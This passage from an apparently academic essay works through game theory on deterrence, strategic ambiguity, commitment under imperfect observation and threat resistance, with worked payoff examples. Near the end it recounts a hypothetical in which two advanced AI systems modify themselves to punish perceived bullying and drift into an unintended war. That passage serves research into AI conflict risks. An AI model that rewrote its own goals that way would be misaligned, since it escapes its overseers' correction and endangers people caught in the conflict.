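Capability is harder to infer from choices. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to compromise partly because they thought Japan would not dare attack. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made it less likely to win. If Russia had had a Predictor of choices, the Predictor would have foreseen the attack without knowing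 anything about the Japanese army. It could also have inferred that Japan's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance, but it would not have known whether they were right.

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) analyses a small power that may have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. One example is Saddam Hussein, who had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt about this because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The paper calls this "deterrence by doubt", a phrase taken from earlier writers. Israel may be ambiguous about its nuclear weapons for a different reason, to deter attacks without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

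In their model, the small power decides whether to invest in weapons, and the investment succeeds with some probability. Inspectors can find out whether it is armed, but not whether its leader is a "crazy" type who might share the weapons with terrorists. The big power may be a hawk or a dove, whose decision doesn't depend on what inspectors find. Or it may be an opportunist that would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one with a normal leader.

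Grossman's argument suggests that armed countries should invite inspectors and that everyone should take a refusal as a sign of weakness. That is one equilibrium of the model (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone). In another, nobody allows inspections. An unarmed country refuses because opportunists would attack it if they knew. An armed country refuses because the big power would take unexpected openness as a sign that its leader was crazy. Refusing therefore doesn't reveal that a country is unarmed. This differs from the apples example because proof of the weapons would also change what the big power believed about the leader's sanity, which inspectors cannot check.

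Ambiguity can benefit the big power as well. If inspections always reveal whether the small power has weapons, being unarmed is so dangerous that the small power is certain to invest in them, given the costs that Baliga and Sjöström assume. If doubt already provides some protection, it may invest less often. When weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power prefers ambiguity, but the small power may or may not. Ambiguity protects an unarmed country from the more cautious opportunists, but the more aggressive ones may attack an armed country that they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. Doubt about weapons can also provoke an attack, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows.

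A Predictor of choices would remove only part of this ambiguity. It could forecast whether the small power would invest, but if success depended on chance, it would not know whether an investment had succeeded. If the big power knew that a country had not invested, that country would lose the protection of ambiguity and so have a reason to invest. A big power that could forecast such decisions might therefore face more armed countries than one that had to guess. Baliga and Sjöström do not discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from how ambiguity works in their model.

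Suppose a country has two enemies, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Any clear disclosure of its strength may provoke one of them. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* derives conditions under which ambiguity is an equilibrium, and these depend partly on how accurate the enemies' intelligence is.

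When a defender chooses where to place its defences, the conflict is closer to matching pennies. A military base does not publish a map of its booby traps, as Peter Swire observes in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), although software developers often have to reveal much of their code before others will trust it. Yet the risk analyst Vicki Bier, summarising research with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, reports that a defender prefers to make the allocation of its defences public. One reason is that a defence cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it.

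Whether openness is safe depends partly on whether the defence can be divided. Suppose a defender has to protect a harbour worth 100 and a warehouse worth 40, and that spending a given share of its budget on a target reduces an attack's chance of success there by the same share. If it spends 71.4 percent on the harbour and the rest on the warehouse, its expected loss is 28.6 whichever target is attacked, so it can publish these figures. If it has only one patrol, which can't be split between the two, it can get the same expected loss by sending the patrol to the harbour with probability 0.714, but it then has to hide where the patrol is. Against an attacker that can predict where the patrol will be, its best option is to always guard the harbour and accept the loss of 40 at the warehouse.

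Secrecy about spending becomes more useful when the defender has other secrets. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender that can disclose correct information about its defences, incorrect information or none. The defender could strictly prefer secrecy or deception if the attacker was uncertain about, for example, the defender's costs or how much it valued the target. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends this to repeated encounters. In each period the defender chooses between short-term measures, such as police patrols, and lasting investments, and it may lie about its choice. In the simulations, some defenders gain by imitating others that are less attractive to attack. If the attacker sees what the defender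 really did after each period, this works only once, because the attacker can then infer what kind of defender it faces. The simulations cover only two kinds of defender and leave out random strategies, so they show that deception can benefit a defender but not how often.

In a 2007 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, a defender hides its weaknesses without lying. As Zhuang and colleagues describe it, the defender knows which of its targets are most vulnerable but ignores this when it distributes its defences, so the attacker cannot infer the weak points from the spending. A Predictor could forecast that distribution perfectly and learn nothing from it about which targets were vulnerable. It would need access to what the defender knew, which a detailed enough simulation might provide, and even then it would learn only what the defender believed about its own weak points.

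The table summarises the comparison, with C at 300 and, for the Predictor, an accuracy of 0.99 unless concealment reduces it.

| | Attacker that has to guess | Attacker that predicts choices |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of its decision | How common retaliators are among defenders that look alike | A forecast of this defender's reaction |
| Non-retaliator's expected loss | 0 if more than a quarter are retaliators, 100 if fewer | 99 |
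| Retaliator's expected loss | 0 if more than a quarter are retaliators, 400 if fewer and it cannot prove what it is | 4 |
| Value of concealment to a non-retaliator | 100 if more than a quarter are retaliators and stay silent, otherwise 0 | 0 if the forecast stays accurate, 49 if it becomes a coin toss |
| Effect of concealment on a retaliator | None if more than a quarter are retaliators, a loss of up to 400 if fewer | None if the forecast stays accurate, a loss of 196 if it becomes a coin toss |
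| Retaliation by a random device | Deters if the known odds exceed 25 percent | Deters on the same terms, unless the attacker forecasts the draw |
| Hidden capability | Can deter or provoke | Partly survives, because the outcome of a choice may depend on chance or on facts the Predictor lacks |
| Hidden location | Can protect | Survives if an unpredictable draw decides the location |

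## Why a small chance of error can undo commitment

The attacker in the deterrence model acted on whatever it forecast. An attacker that knows its forecasts are sometimes wrong might instead decide how much to trust each one based on what it already believes about defenders. Economists have studied this problem in leader-follower games since the 1990s, and some concluded that even a tiny error in what the follower sees can eliminate the leader's entire benefit from commitment.

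### Bagwell's example

Models of commitment usually assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption and dropped the second. In his example, two players each choose between S and C. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first:

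| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the players choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays C too, and the leader gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the follower does best by matching it. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so the leader plays S.

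Now suppose that the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong with probability ε, say 1 percent. Then there is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. If the follower knew that she would play S, he would attribute any report of C to error and play S anyway. But then she could switch to C without changing his move, and get 6.

There is an equilibrium in which the leader always plays C. A follower who is sure of C dismisses any report of S as an error and plays C. Against him, the leader gets 4 from C and 3 from S, so she plays C. This is the only equilibrium without randomising, and she does no better in it than if the follower had seen nothing. The same is true even if the report is wrong only once in a million times. The argument fails only if the report is never wrong, because the follower then cannot dismiss a report of S as an error.

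The argument relies on the definition of equilibrium, under which the follower already knows the leader's strategy. If that strategy involves no randomness, he knows her move before the report arrives, so he learns nothing from an unreliable report.

### A leader who is almost certain to keep her commitment

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation when the error is small.

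To find it in the example, start with the follower. Playing S rather than C gains him 1 if the leader played S and loses him 1 if she played C. He is therefore indifferent when he thinks the two equally likely. If she plays S with probability *p*, a report of C is false with probability *p*ε and true with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − ε). These are equal when

*p* = 1 − ε.

With an error rate of 1 percent, she plays C one time in a hundred, so a report of C is as likely to be true as false. A report of S is almost certainly true, so he responds by playing S.

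Let *y* be the probability that he plays S after a report of C. The leader is willing to randomise only if both of her moves pay the same on average:

5 − 2ε(1 − *y*) = 4 + 2ε + 2(1 − ε)*y*.

This gives

*y* = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε),

which is about 0.49 when ε is 0.01. Her average payoff is

5 − ε/(1 − 2ε),

or about 4.99. Even at an error rate of 10 percent, she gets 4.875. The equilibrium disappears when the error rate exceeds 25 percent, because *y* would have to be negative.

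The leader's occasional lapses give the follower a reason to read the report. As in matching pennies, she needs to hide only the outcome of her random draw. The equilibrium here depends on the follower knowing the probabilities she draws with.

In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability ε and averages about 4.01. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory for choosing among equilibria, and it selects the one that gives the leader 4.99. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of the defence to games with many players. They show that, except for special payoffs, the game with perfect observation has at least one equilibrium with only credible threats whose outcome remains nearly an equilibrium outcome when the error is small.

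Players may not arrive at the favourable equilibrium even though it exists. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, compared several models of how populations learn to play the game. In nearly all of them the no-commitment outcome can prevail, and often it is the only long-run result. In one example, players imitate success or respond to what others are doing, and occasionally try something at random. If these experiments are rare and each population has more than 1/ε members, where ε is the chance of error (more than a hundred members for a 1 percent error), play ends up at no commitment almost all the time. The commitment outcome prevails outright only in a model where everyone in an infinite population gradually switches to the current best reply, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic.

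One weakness of the favourable equilibrium is that the players are indifferent between their options, so they have no reason to keep to the exact odds. In the no-commitment equilibrium, by contrast, anyone who deviates does strictly worse.

### Doubt about what kind of leader it is

So far the follower has known the leader's payoffs. Maggi's *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* examines what happens when the leader also has private information. A variation on Bagwell's game, different from Maggi's model, suggests why private information could matter.

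Suppose that reports are wrong 1 percent of the time and that 2 percent of leaders always play C for reasons of their own. Even if every other leader plays S, a report of C is now true about two times in three, since 0.02 × 0.99 is roughly twice 0.98 × 0.01, so the follower acts on it. An ordinary leader gets 4.98 on average by playing S and 4.02 by playing C, so she plays S and has no need to randomise.

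If instead 2 percent of leaders always play S, the no-commitment outcome is no longer an equilibrium. If all the other leaders played C, a report of S would be true about two times in three, so the follower would respond by playing S. The other leaders would then want to play S too. In the only remaining equilibrium, 99 percent of all leaders play S.

In both cases, a little doubt about the leader's character restores most of the value of commitment. If she could prove that she was an ordinary leader, Bagwell's difficulty would return. Privacy helps her because the follower reads the report only if he is unsure what it will contain.

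### When the follower has to pay to look

Perfect observation can also fail to help the leader if it costs the follower something. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies this problem theoretically, and *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Morgan and Várdy, 2004) studies it in the laboratory.

The reasoning in Bagwell's example is much the same. A follower who is sure that the leader will play S won't bear the cost of looking, and a leader whom nobody watches plays C. But suppose looking costs him *k*, less than ½, and she plays C with probability *k*. Looking then saves him 1 with probability *k*, so its expected benefit equals its cost and he is indifferent between looking and playing S without looking. If he looks half the time, C gives her an average of ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5, the same as S, so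 in this equilibrium she keeps the full value of commitment.

Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a similar equilibrium in contests where the second player chooses how precise a signal of the first player's move to buy. In this equilibrium, commitment keeps its full value, and the first player earns even more than if observation were free and perfect.

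Not every game has a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the leader's action has even a small cost, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower could not observe it at all. These games include common models of firms that compete in quantities or prices. Bagwell's example, with its two options for each player, may therefore make commitment look sturdier than it is. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, for example if they choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes.

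### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The payoffs posed the same problem as Bagwell's. A leader earned 4.80 German marks if both players chose S and 3.20 if both chose C. The students were split into three groups of 40, half leaders and half followers, and each group had a different error rate (0, 1 or 10 percent). Each student played five rounds, each against a new opponent.

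In the groups with errors, each leader wrote her move on a sticker inside an envelope. She then drew one of 100 numbered chips that determined whether the experimenters would write the true move or the false one on the outside. The follower replied before opening the envelope. Because play at a 10 percent error rate was still changing after five rounds, Huck and Müller ran a ten-round session at that rate with 22 new participants.

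| Error rate | Leaders who played S in the first round | Leaders who played S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 percent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Beginners facing a 10 percent error rate behaved roughly as Bagwell's argument predicts, but experienced players did not. Leaders learned to play S because followers believed the reports. Followers who received a report of S answered with C only 16 times in more than 200. Leaders whose moves were observed without error never settled on S as fully. Huck and Müller think these leaders grew bored with a game they had understood by the second round.

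Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached the equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens. The leaders' choices in the last round are compatible with it, but the test is weak because the two groups had only 20 and 11 leaders. The followers' choices across all sessions fit less well. In equilibrium, followers should answer a report of C with S about 49 percent of the time when the error rate is 1 percent, and 37.5 percent of the time when it is 10 percent. In Huck and Müller's tables, followers did so in 14 of 102 cases, or about 14 percent.

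Those followers had good reason to believe the reports. In the last three rounds of the longer session, 2 of the 11 leaders still played C. They were the same two each time, and later said C had seemed less risky. With that many leaders playing C and an error rate of 10 percent, a report of C is true about two times in three. A minority who play C for their own reasons can therefore support everyone else's commitment without anyone having to randomise.

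A later experiment, *Noisy leadership* (Gueth, Muller and Spiegel, 2006), used a different kind of error, in which followers either saw the leader's action perfectly or saw nothing. Leaders had a greater advantage when followers were more likely to see the action, but the advantage was smaller than theory predicts.

In Bagwell's example, it makes a large difference whether the follower knows when he has failed to see the leader's move. Suppose that he sees the move with probability *m* and otherwise gets no report. If he expects S, he plays S when he sees nothing. A leader who switches to C then gets 4*m* + 6(1 − *m*) on average, which is less than the 5 from playing S whenever *m* exceeds ½. So the leader can commit to S with certainty if the follower sees the move 51 percent of the time and knows when he has seen it, but not if the follower always gets a report that is 99 percent reliable.

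### An attacker that weighs its forecasts

The attacker in the deterrence model holds back when it thinks retaliation more than 25 percent likely. Suppose that its forecasts are right 99 percent of the time about retaliators and non-retaliators alike, and that it also knows how common retaliators are. If their share is π, the probability that a defender would retaliate after a forecast that it would not is

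0.01π / (0.01π + 0.99(1 − π)).

This exceeds 25 percent when π is above about 97.1 percent. For example, if 98 percent of defenders are retaliators, about a third of those the attacker forecasts to be harmless would strike back. The attacker would lose 16 on average by attacking one of them, so it attacks nobody.

At the other extreme, if fewer than about 0.34 percent of defenders are retaliators, most of those forecast to retaliate are harmless, so the attacker ignores its forecasts and attacks everyone. It acts on its forecast, as the Predictor in the earlier model did, only when the share of retaliators is between these limits.

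| Accuracy of the forecast | Share of retaliators below which it attacks everyone | Share of retaliators above which it attacks no one |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3.6 percent | 75 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.34 percent | 97.1 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.03 percent | 99.7 percent |

When nearly all defenders are retaliators, a non-retaliator has no need to hide. The attacker probably forecasts its behaviour correctly but still leaves it alone, so its expected loss falls from 99 to zero. A lone retaliator among non-retaliators is attacked even though the attacker forecasts its reaction correctly 99 times out of 100, because the attacker dismisses the forecast as an error. The retaliator then loses 400 instead of an expected 4. To deter the attack, it needs further evidence, such as a costly signal, or a more accurate forecaster. Concealment has the same value as in the earlier comparison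 only when the share of retaliators is between the two limits.

If defenders can choose their disposition, their choices resemble the leader's in Bagwell's game. When nobody retaliates, a defender gains nothing by becoming a retaliator, because the attacker would not believe a forecast of retaliation. When everybody retaliates, the attacker ignores forecasts of weakness, so a defender could become a non-retaliator without provoking an attack. One reckless attacker in a hundred, as in the earlier pool, is enough to make some defenders switch.

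With C at 300, there is an equilibrium in which about 97.1 percent of defenders are retaliators and ordinary attackers attack about 3 percent of the defenders they forecast to be harmless. The attackers are indifferent about attacking these defenders, and retaliators and non-retaliators both expect to lose about 4.1, so nobody gains by changing. Deterrence therefore remains almost intact, although about 3 in every 100 defenders would not retaliate if attacked.

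### Why Newcomb's Predictor is different

Bagwell's argument does not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the problem stipulates that the Predictor always acts on its forecast. The Predictor does not consider whether the forecast might be mistaken, and it has nothing to gain by overruling it. Even if everyone else took one box, an agent who took both would find the opaque box empty with probability *q*.

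Suppose instead that the Predictor's reading of each person were right 99 percent of the time, and that it wanted only to fill the box for one-boxers and leave it empty for two-boxers, with both kinds of mistake equally bad. It would weigh each reading against what it knew about people in general. If it were certain that everyone took one box, it would dismiss any reading to the contrary and fill every box, so an agent who knew this could take both and leave with $1,001,000. If it were certain that everyone took both, it would leave every box empty, and a one-boxer would get nothing even if it had read her correctly.

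In this game's version of van Damme and Hurkens' equilibrium, 99 percent of people take one box. When its reading indicates two-boxing, the Predictor still fills the box about 99.9 percent of the time. It leaves the box empty just often enough to cancel the advantage of the extra $1,000, so people average about $999,990 whichever choice they make.

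## Hiding the point at which one gives in to a threat

A retaliator wants an attacker to foresee its reaction, but the target of a threat may prefer that nobody foresees his, because most people would give in if the stakes were high enough. If someone could destroy the planet and threatened to do so unless the target handed over £100, the target should pay, even if he normally refuses such demands. His capitulation threshold is the size of threat above which he would give in.

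### The case for secrecy

Refusing to give in to a threat may hurt at the time, but people known for refusing receive fewer threats. An exception for enormous threats seems to do little harm, since these are usually harder to prepare and so less common. The best position would be to have a reputation for never giving in but be willing to do so when the stakes are extreme. The reputation would deter most threats, and a person in this position could still escape disaster if an enormous one came anyway. Such a person has a reason to hide their threshold for giving in, because anyone who learned it could exploit them, even with only one opportunity to threaten them.

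To hide the point at which he gives in, he would have to say little about how he makes decisions, conceal the occasions on which he has paid, and avoid people who seem to be testing him with larger and larger threats. If he kept quiet only about the times he had paid, his silence would reveal them, so he should refuse to discuss any threats he has received. He may also need to hide the limits of his reasoning. If he calculates for a fixed number of steps and then acts on the best answer so far, an opponent who knew the number could construct a situation just complicated enough to mislead him.

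In an example with invented figures, a threatener demands $100 and sets up a mechanism that automatically does $1,000 of damage if the victim refuses. The setup costs her $20 whether or not he pays. If she cannot tell which victims would pay, she profits only if more than 20 percent of them would. Below that share, secrecy protects the payers by pooling them with those who would refuse, just as pooling protected non-retaliators in the deterrence model.

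Simply claiming to be a refuser adds little, since payers can make the same claim.

### What a Predictor does with the threshold

A Predictor can forecast how a particular victim would respond to threats of various sizes, so it doesn't need to know how common payers are. It can find his threshold without sending test threats that might put him on his guard. It then threatens him with damage just above that threshold whenever doing so is profitable. If preparation costs $20 for every $1,000 of damage, a victim with a threshold of $1,000 loses $100, and the threatener profits by about $80.

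At that rate, a threat of more than $5,000 costs over $100 to prepare, so a victim with a threshold above $5,000 is safe from a demand for $100 even if he publishes the threshold. The argument for secrecy depended on enormous threats being expensive, but if they are, he may not need to hide that he would give in to them. If they are cheap, he does need to hide it, but a good Predictor will find out.

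A high threshold also fails to protect him if the threatener can raise her demand. Suppose that, once a threat exceeds his threshold, he would pay any sum smaller than the damage. A threat of $6,000 in damage then costs her $120 to prepare and could bring in almost $6,000. To be safe, he has to limit how much he would pay as well as when he would pay.

### Refusing every threat

Refusing every threat is the simplest policy that still works when others know it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a computer program that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She has a virus that, once released, would crash the market unless the program paid her $100 million within a day. A crash would cost each of them at least $150 million. She is very cautious, so she will release the virus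 only if she is quite sure that the program would pay.

Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program were going to refuse, she would foresee that too and not release it. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want the program to choose the best policy and follow it whatever it observes, almost as if it could not tell whether the virus was real or part of the researcher's prediction. A program that would pay has a reason to hide its code from her, but one that would refuse is better off if she reads it.

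In a second case, the program thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. She asks for $100 million if there is no scandal and she predicts that the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. Once the program receives her message, which explains this rule, evidential decision theory recommends paying because that would be evidence that there is no scandal, although it cannot prevent one. On average, a program that would pay loses $100.2 million and a program that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

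Both examples assume a perfect Predictor. Against a threatener who acts on forecasts of accuracy *q*, the comparison works as it did for the retaliator in the deterrence model. If *s* is the damage and *d* the demand, refusing is the better policy when

*s*/*d* < *q*/(1 − *q*).

If the Predictor is 99 percent accurate, the victim should refuse as long as the damage is less than 99 times the demand. So even someone who judges whole policies should give in above some level of damage if the Predictor is fallible, though that level may be very high. In Schwarz's extreme case, the victim can escape ruin by paying one dollar. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million predictions.

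Some governments announce that they never pay ransoms. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay, but only the United States and Britain kept it. A Predictor would act on what it predicted a government would do when a hostage's life was at stake, so the announcement would protect a government only if it caused that government to refuse.

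### Giving in openly but seldom

Someone who always refuses suffers the full damage whenever someone threatens him by mistake or regardless of his policy. He can reduce this loss by openly giving in at random, as long as he does so too rarely for threats to be profitable. If the demand is $100 and the threat costs $20 to prepare, the threatener expects to lose money if the target pays with a probability below 0.2. This is the same 20 percent threshold that protected payers in the pool, but here one person mixes paying and refusing, and he can publish that policy.

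More generally, let G be what the threatener gains if the victim gives in, H what she loses if he refuses, and F what she would get without threatening him. If he gives in with probability *p*, threatening is unprofitable when

*p*G − (1 − *p*)H < F,

or

*p* < (F + H)/(G + H).

The table applies this to several cases, two of which come from *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Bob may also have a button, which destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his, and which he is certain to press if she presses hers. In another case, one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the last case, two drivers race towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and each loses 100 if they crash. If they tossed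 a coin to decide who swerves, each would get 2 on average.

| Threat or demand | G | F | H | Victim can give in with a probability just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, with a threat that costs $20 to prepare | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 percent |
| Alice's button | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 33 percent |
| Alice's button when Bob would retaliate | 1,000 | 0 | 2,500 | 71 percent |
| $6 of the $10, when an equal split is fair | 6 | 5 | 0 | 83 percent |
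| "I will not swerve" | 5 | 2 | 100 | 97 percent |

The more a refusal would hurt the threatener, the more often the victim can give in without making the threat profitable. If the threatener would kill herself along with everyone else by destroying the planet, the victim could openly hand over the £100 almost every time. Bob's willingness to retaliate likewise lets him pay Alice more than twice as often.

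The victim needs to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. The threatener has a reason to exaggerate how much carrying out the threat would hurt her, because the victim would then think it safe to give in more often. If he knows nothing about her payoffs, he should refuse, or give in only with a very small probability.

This policy fails if the Predictor knows the odds and can also foresee the draw. Suppose the victim pays $100 with a probability of 0.19. A threatener who knows only the odds would lose $1 on average by threatening him, so she doesn't. A threatener who can foresee the draw threatens him only when he is going to pay, and makes $80 each time. The victim then loses $19 on average, whereas he would lose nothing to a perfect Predictor if he always refused.

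Even a poor forecast of the draw is a problem. If the Predictor forecasts both paying and refusing with accuracy *q*, the victim in this example has to keep his probability of paying below

(1 − *q*)/(1 + 3*q*).

| Accuracy in forecasting the draw | Highest safe probability of paying |
|---|---|
| 50 percent (no better than a coin) | 20 percent |
| 60 percent | 14 percent |
| 90 percent | 2.7 percent |
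| 99 percent | 0.25 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 |

A victim who gives in 19 percent of the time is already worth threatening if the forecasts are right 52 percent of the time. When the forecasts are right 99 percent of the time, openly giving in at random is hardly different from always refusing.

### Whose policy comes first

All these policies work only if the threatener responds to the victim's policy. If the victim responds to the threatener's policy instead, the threatener has the advantage. Suppose a baron has had an affair with a countess. If he reveals it, both lose 100. She can pay him 10 to keep quiet. He chooses among four tactics, and she treats his tactic as fixed and chooses her best reply.

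| Baron's tactic | Countess's best reply | Result for him | Result for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the affair only if she does not pay | Pay | +10 | −10 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Do not pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it whatever she does | Do not pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal it | Do not pay | 0 | 0 |

The baron therefore chooses blackmail. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace, since he expects never to have to do it. If he instead assumed that she would never pay, he would do best to keep quiet, and neither would lose anything. The payoffs are the same in both versions, but the leader and follower have changed places. They cannot both be right that the other will adapt. If both act on that belief, she refuses, he reveals the affair, and each loses 100.

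The better forecaster doesn't necessarily become the leader. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game they credit to Slepnev, in which a human plays against an agent that can simulate him completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't know exactly how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, it will foresee this and write 1. He is right, so he gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

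The agent could have prevented this by giving in at random. Suppose it answered 9 with 1 slightly less than five times in nine, and with a higher number otherwise. Writing 9 would then earn the human a little less than $5 on average, so he would do better to write 5, provided he understood the agent's policy. If he misunderstood it and wrote 9, both would get nothing about four times in nine.

Forecasting can also hurt the agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she has much more computing power than the Predictor, so she can simulate it and learn its forecast before she chooses. If she then picks whichever option is better given the contents of the opaque box, she takes both boxes. The Predictor doesn't need much computing power to foresee that, and it leaves the opaque box empty. She would have done better to commit to taking only the opaque box, without simulating the Predictor.

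*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* considers formal versions of this problem in which the agent searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. She cannot prove that the Predictor's own axioms are consistent, so one could argue that she is right to take both boxes. In a version from *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, her axioms do allow her to trust the Predictor. She can prove that taking one box leads to $1 million and cannot prove that any choice leads to more, so she takes one box. This suggests that she loses by using her computing power to find out the forecast and then treating the forecast as independent of her choice, and that the computing power does no harm in itself.

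### Racing to commit

If the leader has the advantage, each side has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this can lead to disaster among agents who care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents give in to credible threats because they ignore whether an opponent created the situation by bullying them, and they make threats when they expect others to give in. When two of them drive towards each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both throw it out before either sees the other do so.

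As in any leader-follower game, the outcome depends only on whether an agent settles its policy before it learns or works out the other's, not on the order in time. Thinking longer can therefore hurt an agent, because it may discover the other's commitment and then feel compelled to accept it. Kokotajlo adds that an agent whose thoughts others can observe cannot bluff, so it is under constant pressure to commit quickly. Losing secrecy may thus lead to hasty commitments as well as honest ones.

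Kokotajlo gives the example of two advanced AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are formulas for dividing gains fairly, but they sometimes give different results. Years later the systems meet and become locked in a war that neither intended. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on it.

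Giving in at random removes some of the incentive to race. If an opponent accepts a demand for $6 out of $10 slightly less than five times in six, the player who makes it gets less than $5 on average, however early he committed to it. But the opponent must have settled on this response without regard to the demand, which is itself a kind of commitment. The player who demands $6 may sincerely think it is his fair share and have settled on his demand for the same sort of reason. They then fail to agree about one time in six, and more often if their ideas of fairness are further apart, though the loss is usually smaller than if both refused to give way at all.

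### When it pays not to look

An agent who might give in to a threat can avoid learning about the other side's commitment. The countess, for example, could burn the baron's letters unread. If he foresees this, he gains nothing by writing to blackmail her, just as a leader gains nothing from a move that the follower doesn't observe. This may suit someone who doesn't trust herself to refuse, since she can't give in to a demand she has never read. It works only if the baron can't force the message on her, for example by shouting it through her window.

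Burning letters unread also helps the countess only if the baron can foresee that she will do it and hasn't already committed himself. If he has set up his blackmail without considering how she would respond, she loses 100 by burning the letter, instead of the 10 she would have paid after reading it. Suppose that every baron would blackmail a countess who reads her letters and pays, but only a share *u* would blackmail one who burns them unread. Burning them is better if 100*u* is less than 10, so her policy must deter more than nine in ten barons.

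*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), at first relied heavily on the argument that an agent could easily resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author withdrew this argument because of a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that, if both sides do race to commit and their commitments overlap a little, its proposed solution would keep the overlap from escalating into a disaster.

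Not looking at the other side's commitments protects an agent against those made to influence it. The two agents' commitments may still conflict, however, and avoiding all information about the other agent may make a conflict more likely.

### Threateners who do not respond to refusal

If the countess reads the letters and refuses to pay, she needs the same nine barons in ten to be responsive. More generally, refusing is worthwhile only if the share of threateners who ignore her policy is smaller than the demand divided by the damage. Some may ignore it out of spite, and others because they follow a rule they settled on because most victims pay. Giving in at random reduces the loss to such threateners a little. In the example with a $100 demand and $1,000 of damage, a victim who pays 19 percent of the time loses $829 on average to an unresponsive threatener, compared with $1,000 for one who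 never pays.

A refuser could make an exception for threateners whose behaviour doesn't depend on how victims respond. Everyone steps aside for a falling boulder, because refusing to move wouldn't make boulders fall less often. But if victims give in to anyone who ignores refusals, threateners have a reason to ignore them. For example, a company might send a representative who has no authority to negotiate, so that arguing with him is pointless.

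The victim could narrow the exception to exclude anyone who became unresponsive in order to exploit it, or who works for someone who did. He would give in to a real boulder, but not to a person who had made herself as unresponsive as one because victims give in to boulders. In principle this removes the incentive to become unresponsive, but the victim has to know why the threatener behaves as she does. He can be completely open about his policy, while she gains from disguising her reasons, and he would need to be something like a Predictor himself to see through the disguise.

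### Threats and deterrents

A policy of refusing threats also requires a way to recognise them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same basic payoff structure as bargaining over a trade, because in both, each side does better by agreeing than by letting the worst happen. It defines extortion as threatening to make someone worse off than he would be by default unless he hands over resources, and retaliation as a harmful response to someone else's uncooperative or harmful act. Both definitions depend on what would have happened by default, which is often disputed.

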